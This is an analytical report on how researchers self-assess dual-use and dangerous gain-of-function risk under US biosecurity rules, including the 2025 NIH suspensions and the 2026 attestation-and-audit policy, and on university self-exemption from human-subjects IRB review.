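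Nobody can count how many projects researchers have declared with the form, because it is anonymous and the Biosecurity Office stores no answers. The Office keeps no records because a central file of worrying experiments would attract people who might misuse it. As a result, it can't learn from the answers. It had experts check the content and wording of the questions, but that can't show whether a busy virologist answers them correctly. Institutions could find out without a central file by asking their advisers to count how many conversations led to a change.

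### What biosafety staff reported in 2024

In spring 2024, 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals, about half of those invited, answered a survey about high-risk research at their institutions. The 520 who worked in the United States answered while the 2014 and 2017 policies were in force, shortly before the government announced a replacement.

Of the 407 respondents who answered the question on DURC, 126 (31%) said that their workplace conducted research subject to the policy, 231 (57%) said that it didn't, and 50 (12%) did not know. Their job is to know about laboratory risks, although some were responsible only for preventing accidents. Several may have worked at the same institution, so the 31% is not a share of institutions.

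Answers varied widely with the size of the biosafety team. Only 14% of respondents from one-person teams reported research subject to the policy, compared with 56% from teams of five or more. Large research universities presumably have both more staff and more dangerous pathogens, which may explain the whole difference. But larger teams were also much more likely to review experiments that the policy did not cover (56%, compared with 20% for one-person teams), so a researcher's judgment that their work is not dual-use is more likely to be checked where staff have time to do it.

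Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens are dangerous pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent. Sixty-four respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said their workplace did research that could create them. But only three institutions had submitted such research to the federal health department for the review its 2017 framework required.

The gap between 49 and three has several possible explanations. The respondents may have used a broader definition than the department did. Much of the work may not have been federally funded, so the framework would not have applied to it; 23 of the 64 worked for private organisations. Or the department may have been missing most of the research it was supposed to review. The survey doesn't show which is right, but the gap is too large for everyone to have been applying the same rule to the same projects.

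### Whether risky work is rare or researchers overlook it

Low declaration rates can mean that few projects are risky or that researchers don't recognise the risks. If researchers declare one project in 1,000, those may be all the risky projects, or one in 100 may be risky and researchers recognise only a tenth of the risky ones.

There are good reasons to expect low numbers. Most life scientists don't work with dangerous pathogens, and 94% of the active researchers in the 2007 survey said their work fell into none of the seven categories. Editors and reviewers, who have less reason than authors to deny a problem, also flagged very little. Rappert adds that a senior NIH official reportedly knew of no case in recent decades in which the agency later decided it should not have funded or published research.

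However, outsiders also overlook potential misuse. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on dual-use research, describes a survey in which only 7.7% of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. In the comparison of European grant applications, both experts and applicants rarely identified potential misuse. A lack of concerns from reviewers is therefore only weak evidence that the work carries little risk.

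Rappert gives several reasons why researchers in particular might miss a risk. Many studies have found that few practising scientists are aware of how others could misuse their work, and those who are aware have a conflict of interest when they judge it. They also seldom know much about what attackers want or can do. NIH's ethics course for its own scientists may not have helped, because it told them to expect dual-use research to be very rare (NIH, 2009). That was probably an honest estimate, but it also gives researchers a reason not to look very hard.

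Even an honest and well-informed scientist can miss a risk because most forms cover one project at a time, and each project usually adds only a little to what others have already published. Rappert points to the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which completed a long series of funded and published studies. Researchers might reasonably answer "no" on the form for each study in such a series. To see the risk, someone would have to assess the whole line of research, preferably before it is funded, and a principal investigator applying for the next grant is badly placed to do that.

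A rough comparison suggests that rarity can't explain everything. In the 2007 survey, 82 respondents worked in one of the seven categories. They would make up 0.8% of the 10,000 scientists invited even if nobody who ignored the survey did such work. Nature Publishing Group flagged 0.04% of its biology submissions, about a twentieth of that share. Part of the gap must come from different thresholds, since editors were looking for papers with worrying results, while the categories cover whole types of experiment. Scientists who work in a category also publish many papers on other things. But the gap is wide enough that some failure to notice or report probably contributes to it.

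The larger difficulty is that experts disagree about what counts as risky. Greene and colleagues showed 18 experienced reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students the official definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), then asked how much current work in synthetic biology had the potential to meet it. The experts' average answer was 46% and the students' was 48%, but individual experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. A funder that flags two applications in five years is either missing nearly all the work that these averages would include or using the term in a completely different sense.

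The experts also disagreed when they assessed the same project. Eight to 11 of them rated each of the four iGEM projects, and for some projects their risk ratings spanned four of the five points on the scale. They also disagreed about what the teams should do about the risk. Greene and colleagues infer that committees at different universities would treat similar projects differently. However, the experts rated the projects alone, and they might have agreed more after discussion. The projects were also deliberately borderline, and none would have needed formal review under US policy. Reviewers would probably agree more about an obviously dangerous experiment.

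The evidence partly supports both explanations. Most biologists who answer "no" are surely right. But some don't apply the general label to work that they themselves place in a listed category, and others have dropped projects or withheld results without any record of it in a funder's files. Random audits of the "no" answers would help to separate the two explanations. At least two people should read each file independently, because the experts disagreed so much that the result would otherwise depend heavily on who read it.

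## Written declarations, audits and penalties in US biology since 2025

Most dual-use forms have carried no penalty for a wrong answer, and hardly anybody has checked the projects that biologists declared harmless. The US government's July 2026 policy provides for penalties and random audits. It followed two years of changing rules and a much cruder exercise in which NIH gave its grantees twelve days to report their own dangerous research.

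### A policy withdrawn the day before it took effect

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a single policy on dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter rules, gave it an A minus in an interview with the New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it in many ways clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky research.

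Universities had until May 6, 2025 to prepare for the policy. On May 5, President Trump signed the executive order on biological research, which displaced it. According to Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction*, this invalidated hundreds of hours of work by biosafety officers and scientists. The order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which it defined as work that could have significant consequences for society and that makes an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways. These seven ways closely resemble the older dual-use categories.

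The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought this wording was so broad that it could curtail low-risk studies with large potential benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. OSTP had 120 days to write a full replacement but took 441. In the meantime, researchers had to judge their own projects against a definition only a few lines long.

### The June 2025 deadline

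Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for DGOF research and asked grantees to look for such work in their own laboratories and plan how to halt it safely (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). On June 18, a second notice with the same main title (NIH, 2025) made the search compulsory and gave grantees until June 30 to report any project that met the definition and that NIH had not already identified, including unfunded collaborations. NIH would suspend such projects, or terminate them if they took place in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and would not consider requests for exceptions. The Department of Agriculture also required reports, according to COGR (2025), an association of research institutions.

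At the University of Michigan (2025), faculty who believed their research might qualify had to complete a self-assessment form or contact biosafety staff by June 25. The staff helped them decide, and the university told faculty not to contact NIH themselves, so a researcher's "yes" went through a form of institutional review before it reached NIH. But the process began only if a researcher suspected that a project might qualify, and researchers had a week to work that out.

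NIH's notices don't include the number of projects that grantees declared. That number would show how much self-assessment added to the funder's own search, because NIH had asked only for projects missing from its list. The available counts all come from NIH's internal review. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, reported more than 40 suspended awards, based on articles in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. By its own count, at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had also sent the White House a letter listing another 172 awards for possible suspension.

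NIH's experts had proposed a shorter list. According to Treatment Action Group, the *Washington Post* reported that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. If those were his only additions, the experts' list had about 30 awards.

NIH defended the decision in a post on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. The agency's leaders had asked staff at its infectious-disease institute to list every project that could fall under the definition. The staff made the list, then removed the projects they judged not to be DGOF research. NIH called the removal inappropriate because the final decision would depend on OSTP's future policy. Memoli ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

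A broad first list is sensible if somebody then examines it quickly. In 2025, however, nobody could make the final decision on flagged projects because the policy for doing so did not exist. When it appeared in July 2026, 13 months after the suspension notice, the projects were still on hold. Under the order, flagging a harmless project could halt it for a long time, so the experts had a good reason to leave out projects they considered safe, even if their instructions did not allow it.

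ASM said in a letter that it was alarmed by the suspensions, arguing that they covered research long recognised as essential to public health and already subject to close review. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 tuberculosis awards because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes behind drug resistance or survival in the body, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. The group campaigns for tuberculosis research, so it isn't neutral, but NIH's own reviewers had cleared nearly a dozen of the studies, which supports its case.

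The exercise stopped dozens of projects, but the known suspensions came from a funder searching its own files, so they can't be credited to self-assessment.

### How the 2026 policy works

On July 28, 2026, the White House released the US Government's new policy, dated July 20, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies. The policy divides research into prohibited work, work that needs an outside opinion, and everything else.

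| Classification | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF | Could potentially lead to one of the outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Possible after independent review |
| Neither | Fails the tests above | Ordinary funding review, with a chance of an audit |

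An application passes through several hands:

1. The principal investigator decides which class the project belongs to and attests to the answer in writing. If it may be DGOF or potential DGOF, the investigator works with a committee at the institution on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
2. An officer designated by the institution certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful. The institution also attests that the investigator classified the project correctly.
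3. The funding agency checks the attestations for all proposals it is considering and looks for cases that the investigator and the institution missed.
4. If the agency is considering a potential DGOF project, the investigator and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single independent body for the whole government reviews them and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
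5. The same body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of all negative attestations each year.

The plan in step 4 could change research more directly than any impact statement, because it must include any experimental changes needed to keep the project out of the prohibited class. A plan for doing prohibited work safely would not be enough. If the agency funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

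Investigators must also keep assessing their projects after receiving funding. If an ordinary project begins to look like potential DGOF research, they should halt it, analyse the risk and inform the agency. If it may have become DGOF research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This partly solves the problem that researchers know least about a project's dangers when they apply for funding.

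Even without deliberately lying, an investigator who fails to recognise and report unanticipated DGOF research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Funding contracts must state that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who obtain federal money by deception.

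Some research remains outside the rules. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is not prohibited unless it involves a country or entity of concern. Institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to adopt similar procedures, but those with federal life-science funding must look for risky projects that others pay for and report them to their main federal funder each year.

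### The chance of finding a wrong "no"

If the independent body audits the full 25% of negative attestations and its auditors recognise four out of five errors, an audit would have a 20% chance (0.25 × 0.8) of exposing a particular wrong "no" that year. Auditors would not read 75% of the wrong answers, and would read but miss another 5%.

The 25% is a maximum, so the body could audit far fewer. If the yearly risk is *p* and the audits are independent, a researcher who files one wrong "no" every year faces a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ after five years.

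| Share audited | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of at least one exposure in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 8% | 34% |
| 5% | 4% | 18% |

The five-year figures are probably too high, because auditors who don't recognise a type of risk once may well miss it again in the same researcher's next proposal. But the figures cover only the audit, and the institution's officer, the funding agency and the researcher's colleagues could all find errors that an audit would miss.

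The workload will probably keep the audit rate low. Suppose that agencies send the body 20,000 negative attestations a year, of which 100 are wrong. Auditing a quarter of the attestations would mean reading 5,000 files containing about 25 of the errors. If the auditors recognised 20 of those, they would find one error for every 250 files they read. The body would also have to review potential cases within 90 days.

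The government could estimate the number of false negatives even from a smaller audit. In this example, it would divide the 20 false negatives that auditors found by the 25% audit rate and get 80. The true number is 100, because auditors miss some of the false negatives in the files they read. The government could measure how many they miss, and correct its estimate, by giving them a few test files with known answers.

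### Incentives to declare, hide or avoid a risk

Answering "yes" to DGOF ends the application. A researcher who answers "potential DGOF" must write two analyses, wait for an outside recommendation and perhaps redesign the experiments. Answering "no" avoids all of this unless someone finds that the answer was wrong.

Suppose an investigator cares only about funding and has a project that would be banned after an honest answer. If the chance of exposure is 20%, and exposure means losing the project and future grants, a false "no" brings in more funding on average whenever the lost future grants are worth less than four times the project. At an audit rate of 5%, those grants would have to be worth 24 times the project to remove the financial incentive to lie. Five years without federal money would close many university laboratories, so the full audit rate might deter most of them. It would have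 less effect on a laboratory with a rich private donor.

Few scientists are likely to reason so coldly, and many wrong answers will come from people who never noticed a risk. Penalties can make those researchers read the definitions more carefully, but can't give them the expertise to foresee how someone might use a result. Punishing researchers for missing a danger could even discourage those who notice it late from reporting it, because a report in a project's third year raises the question of why nobody saw the problem in the first year.

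The institution has nearly the opposite incentive. Its officer certifies the application but gains little from any one project, and a mistake could endanger the whole institution's funding. The cautious choice is to call every doubtful project "potential DGOF". Some extra reports are useful, because the investigator may be the only person who thinks the project is safe. But if hundreds of routine studies reach the independent body, it will have less time for the few that matter, and researchers will wait longer for an answer. The tuberculosis suspensions are the best available warning about over-inclusion, although NIH's leadership caused them, not a cautious university.

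Other researchers may avoid the subject altogether, without lying or filling in extra forms. Funders can cause this without requiring an attestation. Before the new rules, for example, Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University proposed giving ferrets a mutated bird flu virus. The project cleared the strictest federal safety review, but NIH rejected it. According to a news excerpt posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, Sutton said officials had advised him to pursue different experiments and had mentioned the controversy over whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory leak.

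Whether such avoidance is good depends on which projects researchers avoid. Some scientists would consider fewer experiments with mutant bird flu a success for the policy. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make research safe instead of risking a ban on work that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease. But he welcomed the policy as a step towards making other countries meet American standards.

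### What biosafety staff expected of the 2024 rules

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day discussion of the policy that never took effect, held in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance professionals and researchers. It is the best evidence on how the people who administer such rules understand them. Most participants supported the policy's aims, but they could not tell which research it covered and wanted definitions of words such as "directly", "reasonably" and "highly". One wanted officials to attach levels of confidence to terms like "likely", as intelligence agencies do.

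Several participants read the policy as covering a huge amount of routine work. One said that scientists alter the host range of fairly low-risk organisms "all the time", and worried about having to review every *E. coli* experiment on campus. Another suspected that officials really meant only the more dangerous groups of pathogens, and did not want to burden researchers only to have the government confirm this later. A participant who feared missing a dangerous pathogen also imagined a committee member who would see them everywhere.

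The required plans for reducing risk were just as unclear, and one participant joked about submitting a plan that said only "do good and be well". Participants asked whether a plan meant cancelling the research, using another organism or limiting who could read the results. They also asked who would judge whether it was good enough.

Participants also expected researchers to adapt their language, and one predicted that principal investigators would "become wordsmiths" and describe their projects in ways that avoided the rules. This would be worse than a false "no", because an auditor who read only the proposal would see the same careful wording as everyone else. Others feared that risky work would move abroad or to institutions without federal funding.

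These are predictions that nobody could test, because the policy was withdrawn. Gillum and colleagues chose participants from different kinds of institution but did not count how many held each view. People who would have to do the paperwork also have an interest in keeping it short. Some complaints may have come from misreading the policy. Participants objected that it covered only human pathogens, whereas Zimmer and Mueller reported that the new rules emphasised risks to plants and animals. But if specialists misread a policy after months of preparation, busy virologists probably will too.

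The 2026 policy addresses some of these complaints. The US Government now gives examples of safeguards for a risk plan, such as restricting access to laboratories and warning publishers before submitting a paper. It also explains that research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

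Other terms are still open to interpretation. A "biological agent" includes any microorganism that can harm a human, an animal, a plant or another living thing, so a researcher's assessment depends heavily on whether the consequences for society would be "significant". These can include trade losses as well as hospital admissions, so a microbiologist has to forecast economic and social effects. One of the seven outcomes is making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to an agent, but Cobb's summary mentions only humans, as the 2025 order did. The mistake is easy to make after so many changes, but on an attestation it could lead a researcher to answer "no" wrongly.

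Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus but was much less sure about this one. In an article excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said its implementation could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

### What is in place by December 2026

The policy has formally replaced its predecessors, but much of its implementation depends on guidance from the funding agencies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that agencies had 120 days to publish the guidance and 90 days to set up the independent review body. The policy itself gives two deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in its implementation section. Counting from July 20, 2026, the review body was due by October 18, and the guidance by November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027.

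By early December the two earlier dates had passed, but it is unclear whether the agencies met them. NIH said in July that flagged projects would stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body were ready. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, is a separate proposal on general laboratory safety and provides neither.

Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to establish their committees, designate their officers and introduce annual training. The text is also inconsistent about which institutions need a committee and an officer. One passage requires them only at institutions that propose or support research with DGOF potential, while another requires them at every institution with federal life-science funding. On the narrower reading, an institution whose researchers all answered "no" might have nobody qualified to question their answers.

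Some universities may wait for clarification. At the 2024 workshop, one participant said that preparations had stalled because colleagues saw no point in acting before the funding agencies issued guidance. The government withdrew that policy seven months later, so the institutions that had waited wasted the least work.

Nobody has yet measured whether the 2026 policy changes which projects researchers propose, redesign or abandon. The independent body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should show how many potential cases reached it. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of negative attestations, the share audited or the errors found. Agencies will hold the attestation records, so they could release these figures without identifying a laboratory or describing an experiment. NIH could start with the number of projects its grantees declared by June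 30, 2025.

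## Researchers who exempt their own studies from human-subjects review

Nobody yet knows how often biologists answer the new federal attestation wrongly, but there is some evidence on a similar question from research on people. Some American universities let researchers decide whether their own studies need IRB review, and one trial compared researchers' answers with those of IRB staff.

The trial concerned harm to participants, such as a leaked answer about drug use, and not misuse of the research. A researcher could probably self-exempt a project that uses public posts to identify anonymous writers, without having to consider who else might want the method. Even so, this is the best-measured case of researchers classifying their own work. Federal regulations define the categories, so an answer can be right or wrong, and two parties classified the same studies independently.

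### What counts as exempt, and who may decide

Exempt research has to fit a category in the federal regulations. Scott, Kolstoe and colleagues (2020), in *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews*, list three conditions for surveys and interviews, which need to meet only one: nobody can readily identify the participants; disclosure of their answers could not expose them to prosecution or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation; or an IRB carries out a limited review.

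The regulations don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt. HHS, the US health department, has long recommended that investigators not decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. But it accepts that a university could design a procedure that addresses this conflict and researchers' incomplete knowledge of the rules. For example, researchers could complete a form with simple yes-or-no questions and then start work immediately. HHS's main concern is whether the procedure leads to correct decisions.

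Universities differ widely on whether researchers may exempt their own studies from review. Ohio State University's *Exempt Research* policy does not allow it, and the University of Virginia also forbids investigators to "self-exempt". Under the University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes*, researchers assess their own study first but must wait for an office to verify the result. UC Irvine has let lead researchers decide for several categories of research since April 2018, when it introduced an online tool (*Streamlining IRB Exempt Research Review*, 2018). UC Irvine's 2025 letter, *The Exempt Self-Determination Process at UCI*, states that IRB review of eligible studies "is not required and will not be provided". UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) uses nearly the same words.

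At the University of Utah, researchers answer questions and an algorithm decides whether their study is exempt. The university's *Exempt Research* (2025) guidance makes researchers responsible for the accuracy of their answers, since no IRB reviewer will look at the study. They can ask for a human reviewer instead of the algorithm.

Much of the research that passes through these systems is probably harmless. Agapito, Ng and colleagues used UC Irvine's self-exemption process for *Neuropsychiatric complications and associated management in adolescent and young adult cancer survivors*, an analysis of existing health records. A committee would probably have added little, because the researchers never contacted the patients, and the database's managers had already removed identifying information and required ethics training.

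### The exemption-tool pilot

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork, tested a tool of this kind between 2014 and 2017. The "wizard" took researchers through the government's decision charts. Temple University took part, and its *IRB Wizard* page describes the procedure. Researchers there answered the tool's questions, received an unofficial determination, and copied its reference number into their IRB application, which staff then reviewed as usual.

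Schneider and McCutcheon wrote the pilot's final report in 2018. *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, an Association for Psychological Science article by people who worked on the tool, summarises the results. Ten volunteer universities supplied 542 cases. Researchers needed less than 15 minutes on average. The tool's answer agreed with the IRB's in 81% of the 264 cases it processed completely.

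The tool's developers then reviewed the disagreements and suggested that agreement might have been as high as 94%. They attributed at least 10 disagreements to universities whose own rules were stricter than the federal ones, and up to 23 to investigators who misunderstood the exempt categories. The calculation can be reconstructed from the published figures:

| Cases counted as agreement | Number of 264 | Share |
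|---|---|---|
| Tool and IRB gave the same answer | About 214 | 81% |
| Plus 10 cases with stricter local rules | About 224 | 85% |
| Plus 23 cases of misunderstanding | About 247 | 94% |

The first adjustment is reasonable because a researcher who applied the federal rules correctly hasn't made a mistake, even if the university insists on reviewing a study those rules exempt. The second adjustment removes honest misunderstandings, which are the errors that self-assessment risks, and participants are affected the same way whether or not a mistake was honest. The 94% is therefore a forecast of how the tool might perform if clearer wording prevented every misunderstanding. For the tool that researchers actually used, 85% is the more defensible figure.

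Even 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 264 studies the IRBs judged exempt. If they judged 81% exempt, a tool that always answered "exempt" would also have agreed with them 81% of the time.

The summary also omits the direction of the disagreements, which matters because a study wrongly sent to the IRB is only delayed, while one wrongly exempted misses a review it needed (a false negative). The tool must have been more lenient than the IRB in the 10 cases involving local rules. The other 40 or so could have gone either way, so false negatives made up between zero and 15% of the processed cases.

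### The cases that the tool did not finish

More than half of the 542 cases never received a complete answer. The tool flagged roughly 30% for possible problems such as child participants, prisoners, or an instructor studying his own students. This is a strength because it sent the harder cases to people.

In another 120 cases, the investigators showed signs of struggling with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". That is 22% of all cases, and nearly a third of those that the tool had not already set aside as potentially risky. These definitions come before any question about exemption. For example, data collection that isn't meant to produce general knowledge doesn't count as research, so the rules don't cover it. The confusion counts against the idea that researchers can classify their own studies, although the tool did detect it, which an ordinary form with one box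 to tick would not have done.

The tool itself also did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or substance abuse, in studies that collected potentially identifiable data. A researcher could therefore answer every question honestly and still receive the wrong result. The omission was serious because a leaked answer is one of the main ways a survey can hurt someone.

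In response, the developers added questions about drug and alcohol use, sexual behaviour, mental illness, crime, immigration status and personal finances, and they now refer studies of these topics with identifiable participants to an IRB. They also clarified the definitions, limited the tool to a few common types of research, and moved the disqualifying questions to the beginning. In a demonstration, a researcher learned in under four minutes that their project was ineligible. The 81% figure applies only to the original version. A comparison of the revised version with human review was under way when the Association for Psychological Science published the article.

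Temple's pilot probably made researchers look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The IRB was going to review the study whatever the tool's result, so a researcher gained nothing by giving misleading answers. When an "exempt" result lets researchers start work the same afternoon, some may interpret ambiguous questions in their own favor. Christine DeLussey, who supervises IRB operations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told the journalist Melinda Young that investigators generally want the lowest level of oversight, and that about 10% of studies submitted as exempt don't qualify. But *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* also reports her experience that some researchers request a fuller review than they need, which suggests that not all of them are trying to avoid scrutiny.

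### IRBs also misclassify exempt studies

The pilot treated the IRB's decision as correct, but IRBs make mistakes too. In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) used the federal decision charts to determine what level of review each of 313 IRB-approved protocols should have had.

| Level of review the IRB used | Protocols | Agreement with the federal charts |
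|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

Ten of the 60 exempt protocols (16.7%) should have gone through IRB review. Six needed expedited review, which doesn't involve the full board, and four needed full-board review. With only 60 protocols, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

Professional reviewers were wrong about a sixth of the studies they exempted, which makes the pilot's 81% agreement between researchers and the IRB look better. In some of the disagreements, the researcher may have been right and the IRB wrong. In other cases, both may have given the same wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't prove they were accurate.

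These percentages don't establish that researchers are as good as IRBs, because they measure different things. Hall and colleagues examined only what IRBs had approved, while the pilot covered every study the tool could process. A fair comparison would have specialists apply the federal charts to the same set of studies without knowing what the researchers or the IRB had decided. Hall and colleagues concluded that exempt protocols need more scrutiny, whereas universities with self-exemption tools have chosen less.

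### Self-certification in normal use

The University of Wisconsin-Madison has used a related form since 2013. Deciding whether hospital quality-improvement projects counted as research had been taking up a full-time position, so staff turned their guidance into a series of questions that project leaders could answer themselves. According to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017), formal submissions fell by 30% in the first year and another 30% in the second, or about half altogether. Staff used the time saved to review studies that needed review more.

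This fall in the number of applications is one of the largest changes in behaviour attributed to any self-assessment. The university intended it, and the aim was legitimate, but the fall alone can't show whether the missing submissions were all harmless quality-improvement projects. A few times, people certified research as quality improvement and were stopped and sent back to the IRB because another office happened to check. The article doesn't estimate how many such mistakes went unnoticed.

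Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) included a more deliberate check, requiring researchers to describe their study in writing after completing the yes-or-no form. They could lose the exemption if the description contradicted their answers. Comparing the two should catch people who misread a question, but not those who leave an awkward detail out of both. Iowa State planned to scale back or drop this check once it was satisfied that the tool worked. The university can also question researchers after the study has begun.

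Iowa State, like any university that compares researchers' forms with their study documents, could calculate how often researchers answered wrongly. The universities that use self-exemption tools explain their eligibility rules in detail but don't publish error rates. This is surprising, since UC Irvine has used its system for more than eight years and reading a random sample of self-exempted protocols would take a few days of staff time. The US government, by contrast, has provided for random checks of biologists' attestations.

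Researchers who wrongly exempt their own studies face consequences if someone discovers the mistake. OHRP (2009), the HHS office that oversees IRBs, lists non-exempt research conducted without IRB approval among past violations. Journals may be the more immediate obstacle. *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight* describes investigators who were dismayed to learn that an IRB could not review their study retrospectively, and that they therefore couldn't publish it in a peer-reviewed journal. The risk of being unable to publish gives researchers a good reason to get some kind of document before they start, but less reason to question an exemption they have already received from a tool, because journals will usually accept that document.

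### Redesigning a study to avoid review

A sharp boundary between exempt and non-exempt research gives researchers a reason to design studies that stay exempt. Scott and colleagues report that in the Netherlands, a study that takes a single urine sample from each participant doesn't need review under the medical research law, but one that takes repeated samples over several weeks does. UC Irvine lets researchers self-exempt a benign behavioural experiment only if the intervention lasts minutes or hours within a single day. Its *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* rules also exclude international research and studies that specifically recruit children, prisoners or undocumented people. At Iowa State, researchers can't use the self-exemption tool for projects with outside funding or a collaborator from another institution.

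Some of the resulting changes would be good for participants. If a researcher stops collecting names so that a survey qualifies for exemption, a leak would do much less harm, and nobody has to write a thoughtful statement about risk to achieve this. A clear rule about identifiable data may protect people better than an open question about ethics would.

Other changes would make the research worse. One urine sample can't show how a patient's condition develops. If enough researchers exclude prisoners or undocumented immigrants to avoid paperwork, less will be known about people who are already poorly studied. An exempt study is also awkward to improve partway through, because a substantial change can require a new determination.

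There is very little direct evidence of how often any of this happens. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* argues that inconsistent and unnecessary IRB demands may impede research on bringing proven treatments into everyday care, but it doesn't count studies that researchers narrowed or dropped. The pilot's self-exemption tool can track its users, so such tools could provide some of the missing data. A university could look for researchers who learned that their study was ineligible and came back with different answers, then ask whether they had also changed the study.

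The classification can also depend on a feature that has little to do with risk. 23andMe, which sells genetic tests to the public, submitted a genetics paper to a journal without evidence of IRB review. When the editors raised this, the researchers obtained a report from a commercial review company, which decided that the work was "not human subjects research". *Consent and Internet-Enabled Human Genomics*, the editors' account, explains that the researchers had no personal contact with participants and could not readily identify them. The editors at first found the decision "preposterous", then accepted that it followed federal guidance and common practice. There is no sign that 23andMe collected its data online to escape review, but another company could learn from the case that online collection helps to avoid it.

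### What IRB review adds, and what it costs

Outside review changes studies. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes an observational study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 IRB panels at large medical institutions. The panels requested changes to the consent document in 88% of cases and often asked for changes to the research design. They intervened far more than ethics reviewers at NeurIPS have ever tried to, and they did so before the research started.

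However, the panels did not discuss ways to minimise risk in 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, and they did not compare risks with benefits in half of the reviews. According to *Flying Blind*, some IRB members have told interviewers that they ignore a study's scientific merit or feel unqualified to judge it. Lack of expertise is therefore a problem for reviewers as well as for researchers who assess themselves.

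For low-risk work, review may change nothing. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes how 14 hospitals reviewed the same improvement study. Thirteen arranged their own independent review of the standard protocol, and the fourteenth accepted another IRB's approval. All 14 approved the study without any revision to the protocol or consent form. This is only one study, and its coordinators may have written an unusually good protocol, but twelve of the thirteen reviews look like a waste of time.

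Self-exemption is often compared with IRB review, but it is uncertain whether IRB review itself protects participants, because nobody has measured its benefits properly. Nicholls and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review*, examined nearly 200 papers. More than half assessed the structures and procedures of committees, and many others dealt with membership, members' opinions or the time a review took. Only 13% compared committees' performance with existing standards or legislation, and a committee can meet every standard without preventing an injury. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, had already complained that audits and accreditation focus on structure and process and so can't answer many of the important questions.

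The costs are easier to measure. Scott and colleagues cite a low-risk survey of medical students that needed 84 more IRB reviews at other medical schools after its home institution had declared it exempt. Those reviews took over 50 person-months and cost $120,000, or about $1,400 each. A minimal-risk study of health services needed approval from 17 sites, 15 of which put it before the full board, and the process cost $170,000. These are extreme examples, and much of the expense came from repeating the same review. The United States has since required a single IRB for most federally funded studies at multiple sites.

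Many universities review more than they have to. Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016), in *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, examined policies at the 50 institutions with the most NIH funding and found a problem of "over-compliance", with exempt studies often going through the same process as non-exempt ones. They acknowledge that their count may be too high, because many institutions had no clear policy. Institutions can be blamed for failing to review a study but are rarely blamed for delaying one, and a university compliance officer who spoke to Young after the 2018 revision of the federal rules gave fear of liability as one explanation for the extra review.

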